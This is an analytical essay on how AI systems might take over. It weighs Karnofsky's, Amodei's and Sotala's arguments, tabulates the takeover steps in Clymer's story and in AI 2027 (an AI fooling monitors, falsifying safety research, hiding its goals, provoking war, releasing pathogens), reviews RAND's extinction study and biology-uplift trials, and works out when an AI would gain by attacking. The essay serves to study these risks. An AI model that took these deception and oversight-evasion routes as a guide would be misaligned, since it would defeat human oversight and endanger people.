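So AI workers are arriving in large numbers about ten years earlier than in Karnofsky's example, though they run on computers that companies built to serve customers, not on ones left idle after training. Their skills are also less even than in his example. Karnofsky's argument requires every copy to be able to do whatever a remote worker can, while Denain and colleagues counted workers for a narrow set of tasks. AI has improved a great deal since then, but when Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research, it still answered "not yet". That matters because Karnofsky expects research by the copies to multiply their number.

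These computers also belong to several companies, and customers are using them. Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so a secret population of AI systems would have little spare capacity to run on. But in Karnofsky's main scenario, the AI systems wouldn't need spare capacity, because the copies that conspire are the same ones that do people's work.

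### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about more capable systems in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which each AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. The resources used to train the model can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies would therefore do the work of 10 to 100 million people. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, which is within that range.

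Amodei's view falls between Bostrom's and Karnofsky's. The AI systems he describes are far more capable than ordinary people, but they don't need a secret technology or an intelligence explosion in a single machine. He thinks a country of such systems would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence. He denies that it would inevitably choose to, and says that arguments for inevitability rest on hidden assumptions about how training works. Like Karnofsky, he treats the ability to take over and the wish to do so as separate questions.

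### Bodies, weapons and legal standing

Karnofsky argues that a large number of minds on servers could recruit people, operate robots remotely and make money online, even though they have no hands, weapons or legal rights. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks people would be right to worry about that. Amodei adds that AI systems could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people often carry out work for someone they have never met.

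An AI's lack of legal standing is the easiest obstacle to get around. Sotala cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who showed that a person in the United States can set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts an AI system in charge, and then leave the company. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, argues that such a company could lease property, open bank accounts and sue people. Courts and banks could still act against the company once they knew what it was doing, but by then it might have moved its money.

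Weapons are harder to get, and for these Karnofsky's AI systems need an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. A human ally could rent the site, so that on paper it belonged to a person, or the AI systems could stay on a company's servers and fake the evidence that they were doing their jobs. From either base, they would make money, develop weapons and build robots until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments already hesitate to attack many small countries.

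However, the physical delays that would slow nanotechnology would also slow human-level AI engineers, even 300 million of them. Concrete, for example, would take just as long to set. In the early stages, the AI systems would probably have to seize equipment that people had built. Karnofsky expects people to have connected large numbers of robots and weapons to AI by then, because automation is profitable.

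He doesn't think holding back would make people safe either. If people ran only a few human-level AI systems, there would be unused computing power everywhere, which Shulman compares to "dry tinder". A single escaped AI could hack some servers, copy itself, and find people to rent more. This is possible, but the escaped AI would begin with a handful of copies, so it couldn't rely on outnumbering anyone. It would first have to be very good at hacking and staying hidden, which makes this a different argument from the one about hundreds of millions of workers.

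### Whether the copies would cooperate unnoticed

Much of Karnofsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that the AI systems cooperate. He argues that the balance of power some people expect, in which AI systems owned by different companies and governments keep each other in check, won't help if the systems share goals that differ from ours and coordinate against us. The total strength of AIs against humans is then what matters. He suggests that the systems could conspire by opening email accounts to communicate, but this doesn't explain why they would.

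Amodei offers a reason why their loyalties might fail together. AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few base models, so one mistake could affect most of them. This is the best argument against relying on a balance of power, but having the same flaw is not the same as having a common goal. Two systems that both crave power for themselves are rivals. Sotala also points out that an AI system might create copies without making sure that they share its goals. (OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, discussed later, provide some evidence about cooperation in practice.)

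Rivalry wouldn't necessarily protect people, since in Sotala's third scenario it drives AI systems to attack early. He allows that trustworthy AI systems could help people defend themselves, but warns that defenders must stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. To take over, though, the attacker would also have to keep winning afterwards, against people and any AI systems on their side.

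Karnofsky also expects people to see some warning signs, but doubts that they would act in time. He compares the AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks and then rises up quickly when it sees a real chance. In the meantime, people might catch individual AI systems stealing or lying and still not give up on AI.

Such a secret is harder to keep when more agents share it. Suppose that a million agents are part of a plot and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per month of revealing it. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent will reveal the plot in the first month. People might dismiss the revelation as a bug, as Karnofsky's scenario suggests, but they could also question other copies of the same model and look for the same behaviour. The comparison with revolutions also applies to humans, who might organise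 quickly if they suddenly saw a common enemy.

### Whether strategy is the decisive capability

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that one kind of skill matters more than the number of AIs or their general intelligence. It warns about "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. They would have the skills of outstanding chief executives, generals and politicians, such as predicting what people will do, persuading them, building coalitions and carrying out plans over several years. Such an agent could be bad at many other things. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's cube by hand, for example, it could pay someone to do it.

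The author holds that humanity will have lost on the day someone creates a strategically superhuman agent with neither compatible goals nor limits that people can enforce, even if nothing dramatic happens for some time. A reader objected that he could build an agent on his laptop that met neither condition, give it very little money, and watch it achieve nothing. The author replied that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Another reader pointed out that people with AI advisers would become better strategists too. The author agreed that this might keep people ahead in principle, but expected that AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements.

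The answer about the laptop weakens the claim that strategy is a decisive capability. A brilliant planner without money, computers or followers can't take over anything, and once the definition includes those resources, it no longer describes a single ability. The author says that strategic skill, like intelligence, is not a single capability.

Even so, the essay identifies strategic skill, which Karnofsky assumes AI systems would have. His 300 million copies need it to choose allies, keep a secret, divide up the work and decide when to strike. People have more bodies, weapons and land than any AI system, and would be in danger mainly if they were much worse organised than their opponent. If AI systems turned out to be poor strategists, Karnofsky's takeover and Sotala's classic one would both become much less likely. Neither a gradual handover nor a reckless attack by an AI system that expected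 to lose would depend on strategic skill. It therefore looks less like a decisive capability than a shared premise of the pathways in which AI systems deliberately take power and keep it.

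## Two scenarios from 2025 in which several capabilities combine

Sotala and Karnofsky describe takeovers only in outline. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (February 2025) and the takeover ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) each describe one almost month by month. In both stories, an AI system takes power by using several abilities in turn, including AI research, hacking, persuasion, biology and the control of robots. The steps are specific enough that a reader can ask what each one contributes and whether the story could continue without it.

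### Clymer's story

Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. He expects AI to progress more slowly and to be easier to control. In the story, a company called OpenEye trains an AI system called U3, which gradually takes over the company's research. U3 reasons in a form that people can't read, and its goals drift from the ones its developers intended.

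| Step | Main abilities | What it supplies | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 improves itself until it works 100 times as fast as human experts (by early 2026) | AI research | The skill for every later step | Progress slows, or people learn to read U3's reasoning |
| It takes over OpenEye's computers and falsifies safety research (March 2026) | Hacking, deception | Freedom from monitoring, and vast computing power | A monitor that U3 can't fool or win over |
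| It lets foreign spies steal a copy, reaches the internet and earns money | Hacking, deception | Money, and copies outside OpenEye | Someone notices the copies or cuts off their computers |
| It develops biological weapons in secret | Biology, management of unwitting staff | A way to cripple whole societies | Experiments take too long, or the staff raise the alarm |
| It tricks the United States and China into war (mid-2026) | Hacking, deception | Weakened armed forces | Either government sees through the false evidence |
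| It releases the weapons | Biology | Collapsing states that need its vaccines | Defences slow the spread |
| It recruits survivors, defeats the remaining armies and builds robots | Persuasion, strategy, robots | Lasting control | The armies destroy its bases first |

By January 2027, only 3% of people are alive. Robots outnumber human workers by 2031, so U3 no longer needs people. But it has a trace of morality left and keeps the survivors in comfortable glass domes. The story ends with an AI takeover that permanently disempowers humanity but does not make it extinct.

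None of U3's abilities would be enough alone. Hacking gives it data centres but no territory, and a pathogen wouldn't reach the crews of nuclear submarines, so U3 first starts a war between the great powers. A few steps can go wrong without ending the plan. U3 hopes that the war will turn nuclear, and carries on when it doesn't. It has also planted evidence that blames an outside hacker, in case OpenEye discovers the break-in. It calculates that a clean-up would take nearly six months, which is too long for OpenEye with rivals four months behind.

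The biological step is the hardest to believe. In about four months, U3 produces something that researchers had thought was at least a decade away. Experiments in the story take days and U3 can't hurry them, so it replaces many of them with simulations. This is open to titotal's objection that accurate simulations of chemistry are slow and difficult. The laboratory staff also see clear signs that something has gone horribly wrong, but nobody reports it in time.

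Halfway through, Clymer interrupts the story to admit that he was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was probably "wildly off" about the details. He kept going because he didn't want to end with a superior mind winning in some unexplained way. But he also reminds readers who think the experiments would take too long that U3 is much cleverer than a blogger, which is Yudkowsky's chess argument again. A reader who uses that argument to defend the biological step is relying on a single decisive capability, superintelligence, and the details no longer support the conclusion.

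### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals until February 2027, when China steals one of its models. After that, OpenBrain and the US government are afraid to slow down.

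| Step | Main abilities | What it supplies | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents take over OpenBrain's coding, then its research (March to September 2027) | AI research | Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person | A shortage of computing power, or slower progress |
| Agent-4 hides its goals, and a committee that has seen warning signs votes 6–4 to keep using it (October) | Deception | Time to design a successor | Clearer evidence, or a few changed votes |
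| Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals (November) | AI research | A more capable ally | Agent-4 can't control its successor's goals either |
| Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of company and government leaders (from November) | Persuasion, strategy | Authority over money, research and weapons | Leaders limit its role, or a trusted rival exposes it |
| It directs factories that make a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Engineering, robots | Independence from human workers | The factories grow much more slowly |
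| The American and Chinese AI systems agree to merge into Consensus-1 (2029) | Negotiation | No remaining rival | One of them sides with people |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors (2030) | Biology, robots | Land, and an end to any resistance | Defences against the attack |

In this scenario, the biological attack comes last, long after people have lost control. The story describes December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control. If the biological weapons failed, extinction would be less certain, but Consensus-1 would still run the armies and factories, and people would not regain control. In Clymer's story, by contrast, people still hold most of the physical power when the pathogens appear, so if the pathogens failed, U3 would have to find another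 way to win.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately keep Agent-5's persuasion modest. It gives excellent advice, lobbies, and trades favours, and they think the story would work even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable because OpenBrain's leaders already want to trust it and are afraid of losing to China. The story depends most on earlier steps, in which an AI system automates AI research, has harmful goals, and conceals them well enough for people to keep using it.

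Agent-4 never escapes, and Lifland explained why in an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode *50*, 2026). Most advanced chips belong to the leading companies, so an escaped AI system would fall behind the ones still inside, and people would unite against it if they found it. By staying, Agent-4 gets to advise the most powerful people in the world. Lifland thought an AI system would have the best reason to escape if it couldn't pass on its goals and expected its developers to replace it. U3 does most of its work inside OpenEye's data centres, but it also has copies outside that handle money and contact with people. It turns to violence because rival AI systems are catching up and it can't wait for people to hand over power, the same time pressure as in Shulman's model.

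### Whether people would have better defences too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the ending of *AI 2027* rather than its dates, objecting that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly as they are today. In the same story, medicine cures most diseases by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion.

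Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold, enough to stop even measles. He expects defenders to eventually win against hacking, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. To resist persuasion, people could use their own, slightly less intelligent AI system to check what the stronger one tells them. Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI system that already has a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily.

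Buterin says these defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control everyone's local security, cannot hack all of it at once, and has not convinced people that they don't need it. His multiplication also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures.

Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Abram Demski replied that in *AI 2027* the first condition fails. By 2029 all the best AI systems are on the same side, so they would also be the ones designing the filters, the secure software and the personal advisers. They could build impressive defences against everything except their own plan. Kokotajlo added that surviving the first strike wouldn't be enough. Even with an unhackable power grid, France would still have to beat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. He conceded that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story, and more like a war.

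Tom Davidson, another participant, doubted that the AI systems could hold back without being noticed. He argued that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that experts could also list ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI isn't doing most of them, yet nobody treats this as proof of bad intent. His comparison shows how easily people explain away an omission. The comparison fits a company whose leaders trust their AI, but after a reply from Lukas Finnveden, Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company were suspicious.

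### How many developers are independent

Much of this disagreement is about how many capable AI systems would be outside the conspiracy. If one developer dominates, people have to rely on the AI they suspect to build defences against it, but if there are several, a trustworthy system might build the defences or expose the plot. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that any of them would have one, because making an AI safe takes time and a careful company could fall more than three months behind. Davidson thought that even a six-month delay might be acceptable, since a takeover that depends on building factories takes years.

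*AI 2027* has one clear leader mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the story would have meant rewriting nearly all of it. In the 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said that a close race now seemed more likely because computing power was less concentrated than he and his colleagues had assumed. Steven Veld's later scenario for the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, begins with a race between four developers. A closer race supports Buterin's view, though the lead could widen again. Lifland expects some advantages to go to a single winner, especially if the government favours one developer.

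However, having several companies doesn't guarantee several independent chances of a trustworthy AI, because of the shared training methods that worry Amodei. Demski thought even hundreds of companies would have this problem. Finnveden expected that if all the systems had harmful goals, they would cooperate and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by betraying the others to people, who can offer deals backed by law. Finnveden doubted people would offer enough, and thought they might not be able to tell which system was honest.

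Clymer's story includes this last problem. OpenEye has close competitors, some of whose AI systems are loyal to people, and one of them publicly accuses U3 of having harmful goals. Officials ignore the warning because companies that are behind have an obvious motive to slow the leader down. So independent developers would help only if they could also prove an accusation that people had good reason to distrust.

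### How the dates have held up

The takeover in Clymer's story has not happened on the dates he gave. By December 2026 in the story, the United States and China have fought a war and a pandemic has killed most of humanity. His dates also conflict, since the war starts in July 2026 and the outbreak is supposed to come two weeks later but is dated June.

*AI 2027* doesn't reach its main events until 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. The early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been accurate, but the mid-2026 section, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort, had not. FutureSearch's forecasters had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year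 later FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions looked close to reality.

The title was always a little misleading. 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every task, but the team's median estimates were later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

- In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI system that matches the best human coders by a year and a half.
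- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI system able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

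The last revision came after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Under Kokotajlo's model three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would be unsurprising. In Epoch AI's October tests, AI still couldn't automate AI research. Even so, the forecast now looks roughly right about the speed of AI research, though many people had dismissed it as absurdly fast.

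That supports the first row of each table but provides little evidence about the others. *AI 2027* has a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The two endings share the same history until October 2027, so nothing that has happened so far favours one over the other. Evidence for the takeover ending would have to show that AI systems develop harmful goals and can hide those goals from testers.

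### What a detailed story can prove

If each of the seven steps in Clymer's story has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 50% per step, the chance is below 1%. Each added detail, such as a date or a particular AI's goals, lowers the probability further. Lifland told AXRP that the AI systems' exact goals in *AI 2027* were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

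A forecaster can't avoid this problem by choosing the most likely event at each point. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. A story made up only of best guesses would therefore include too few extraordinary events. Any exact history of the next five years is very improbable, including one in which little changes, so the fact that the exact events in *AI 2027* won't happen is not an objection to it.

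The more important question is whether another detail could replace one that fails. The biological attack in *AI 2027* is replaceable, since Consensus-1 would have other ways to kill people who depend on it for everything. Agent-4's concealment of its goals is much harder to replace, because if people reliably caught AI systems that were working against them, both stories would end early, and so would many variants of them.

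Lifland calls some of the details an "existence proof", meaning they show at least one way events could plausibly go. This helps answer someone who can't imagine how software could defeat people. But a scenario is only as plausible as its least plausible step, and the writers decide how both sides act. In Clymer's scenario, governments believe the forged evidence because his story needs a war. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* reduce this problem, since other people made some of the decisions, but those people couldn't play a superintelligence accurately either.

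Lifland also says that a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. The details that make it vivid can therefore raise a reader's confidence when they ought to lower it. They also make disagreement more precise. Buterin could name the step he rejected, and Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version, predicting that he would struggle to explain who builds the defences before the AI systems can interfere. Lifland and his colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to write a version of their hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months. They couldn't find a course of international politics that allowed the delay and still seemed realistic to them.

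## Engineered pathogens and other extinction pathways, tested one at a time

In both of the 2025 scenarios, AI systems kill most of humanity with biological weapons. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published the same year by three researchers at the RAND Corporation think tank, examines whether an AI system could kill everyone, with a disease or by some other known means.

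Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explained its method in Scientific American. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, which people already worry about. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left a few thousand survivors did not count, since a population of that size could eventually recover.

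### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

RAND considered three ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government might put AI into its chain of command, an AI system might deceive officials with propaganda or false technical data, or it might break into the control systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team "could find no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer gives two reasons why launching every warhead would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI system aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

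Engineered pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that left only a few thousand would have to kill all but about one person in two million. But RAND's team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI system would have to find those people and kill them some other way. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

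People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its own hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI system would have to direct an enormous chemical industry while hiding its purpose from international monitors.

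Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out how much the three results differ. RAND came close to dismissing nuclear war as an extinction threat, left disease open, and found that the climate pathway would work if anyone managed to carry it out. The word "conclusively" in the hypothesis is also a strange standard, because it excludes a plan with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, which most people would want to know about.

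In every case, the team concluded, an AI system would need four things, and its plan would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice what is happening
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed

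Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four, perhaps by accident. Skill in biology is not on the list, since only one of the pathways depends on it. A system with everything on the list except the goal would already be extremely difficult to stop. So RAND's scenarios mostly describe what an AI system could do to people who had already lost control of it, with less about how they would lose control.

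### What separate tests leave out

RAND acknowledged that a capable enemy might use several methods together. For example, a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters.

Suppose three disasters strike in turn and each kills 99% of the people still alive. Humanity would fall from 8.2 billion to 82 million, then to 820,000, and then to 8,200. Any one of these disasters alone would leave tens of millions of survivors, but together they would bring humanity close to the minimum viable population. The third disaster would probably kill a smaller share than the first, though, because people who survive a pandemic are likely to be in remote places that are hard to reach by any means.

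The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, reached a similar conclusion about AI and global security in general. It says the danger lies in how AI tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them, not in biology, hacking or nuclear weapons taken separately. The federation treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and thinks AI may increase all three. If AI doubled each of them, the risk would be eight times as high, but someone who examined only the threat would think the risk had doubled.

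RAND also considered only dangers that people already understand. Its results therefore neither support nor refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky's expectation that a superintelligence will invent something new.

Extinction is also much harder to cause than loss of control. Conquerors rarely need to kill a large share of a population. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and most of the Dutch army surrendered within a day, in a country of almost nine million. An AI system that could force a surrender like this would not need a disease that killed 99.99% of people, and it could decide later what to do with the survivors. But the bombing worked because a German army had already invaded and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. An AI system would likewise need a credible threat of further harm and some way to govern the people who surrendered.

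A disaster can also be enormous without ending human control of AI. A plague that killed two billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors might still be able to switch off every data centre in the world.

### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

Researchers have gathered more experimental evidence on disease than on any other pathway. Most of it concerns **uplift**, meaning how much an AI model improves a person's success at a dangerous task compared with other tools, usually an internet search. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on a written test of practical questions in their own specialities, according to an essay for METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial. He helped run that trial because nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

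*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

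Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a person's odds of success, and its null result is weak evidence against such an effect.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. They chose this combined analysis after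 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does suggest that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners five or ten times as successful.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not recognise, especially when recommending materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to trust the models somewhat less, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

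A second trial, conducted entirely on computers, had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on difficult biology questions and on design and programming problems. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47, with a background in science or engineering, did most of the programming work under one condition or the other. With AI, participants were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, they outscored experts who had only the internet.

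This comparison makes the beginners look somewhat better than it should, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had few participants, and they knew whether they were supposed to have help. But even the bottom of the plausible range, 2.63, is a large effect. AI models working alone often did better on these tasks than the beginners who used them, which may be the most revealing finding.

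The results of the two trials are consistent if AI can supply much of the knowledge that biology requires but little of the manual skill. Neither trial measured how likely an attack would be. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing, so a real attempt would be harder. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, have proper training, and now use much better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

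The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how a stronger result in a future trial would affect their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. They associated a finding that AI made beginners five times as successful with a doubled likelihood of such an outbreak. Presumably they expected other barriers to remain even if skill were no longer one.

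### What the developers conclude

AI companies have become more worried than these trials alone would justify, partly because their models have improved. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to make a new kind. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about both thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

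Such models still lack judgement, among other things. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model made experiments too complicated and could not reliably tell which approaches would work. An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, published by MCNAIR, urged Anthropic to develop new tests for CB-2, run larger trials with people, and have independent experts assess the risk.

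OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. It treats the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry. It also placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model designed for the life sciences, between the two thresholds.

A company may treat a model as dangerous only as a precaution, so these decisions are weaker evidence than a large trial with the same models would be. Even so, they mean that the null result from 2025 is no reason for reassurance about the models of late 2026. The decisions concern how much a model could help a person who wants a weapon.

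### Misuse by people and use by an AI system

The other question is whether an AI system could use a pathogen to gain control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that experts worry about, people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes separate compulsory tests for biological weapons and for loss of control, and expects serious biological risks to arrive first. Separate tests make sense because a perfectly obedient model could pass the loss-of-control test and still fail the biological weapons test. But an AI system that used biology to take over would belong to both categories, and it would face different barriers from a human attacker.

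| Barrier | A person who uses AI | An AI system that seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | May follow good advice badly | Has the knowledge but needs human or robotic hands |
| Materials | Suppliers may refuse or report the order | Needs a helper or a company to order for it, and suppliers may still refuse |
| Production | Needs equipment, money and time to recover from failures | Needs the same, and staff who don't realise or don't mind what they are making |
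| Detection | Must avoid the police and intelligence services | Must also avoid the people who monitor its computers |

Trials with beginners could therefore underestimate what an AI system could do if it hired trained staff or ran automated laboratories, because the beginners' mistakes would no longer limit it. They could also overestimate it, because Active Site's participants had no reason to hide their work and nobody was trying to stop them. A model that refuses dangerous requests hinders a terrorist, but refusals offer no protection if the model itself is trying to build the weapon. Careful suppliers and good disease surveillance would hinder both the terrorist and the model.

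If an AI system overcame all of these barriers, it might gain more by threatening to release its pathogen than by releasing it. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario need a base that governments would hesitate to attack, and the threat of a pandemic might deter an attack. A government that released a pathogen would risk infecting its own citizens, whereas an AI system can't catch a disease. But to make the threat, the AI system would have to reveal that it was hostile, and governments might attack immediately, before it could make more of the pathogen. Governments would also have to believe that the AI system would carry out the threat even though a pandemic would harm the workers it depended on.

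An AI system might instead release a pathogen to cause disruption. If people were about to shut the system down, an outbreak could distract the officials and engineers responsible, and companies with sick staff might hand over more work to AI. This would be risky for the system, because nobody can direct where a contagious disease spreads after its release. A frightened government might take emergency control of data centres, and if investigators traced the outbreak to an AI system, rival countries would have a common enemy.

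Disease is a particularly poor way for an AI system to remove opponents. Political leaders and soldiers have bunkers, medical stockpiles and isolated bases, while the people who repair power lines have to go out to work. An untargeted pandemic could therefore kill many of the people the AI needed and spare many of those best able to fight it. The AI could change this by reserving the only vaccine for people who obeyed, much as U3 makes collapsing states depend on it in Clymer's story. But producing and delivering the vaccine during a collapse would take a large and loyal workforce.

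For an AI system, the greatest drawback of using a pathogen is the loss of human labour. RAND's team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". In the earlier example from Shulman's model of when an AI system would attack, an attack was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 30%. Suppose that a pathogen has a 60% chance of breaking human resistance, but that the AI system has only a 10% chance of keeping its machines running afterwards. Its overall chance of success is 6%, so it should not attack. If robots raised the second figure to 90%, the same pathogen would give it an overall chance of 54%, so it should attack.

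On present evidence, biology is a weak candidate for a decisive capability. It could give an AI system what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, enough to cause a catastrophe, well before it could give the system control of the world. To take over, an AI system would also need machines that run without people, or a threat that governments believed and chose not to resist. An AI system or person that wanted only destruction and did not care about surviving would need neither. That attacker could accept the collapse of the power grid, but would then have no way to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

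## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

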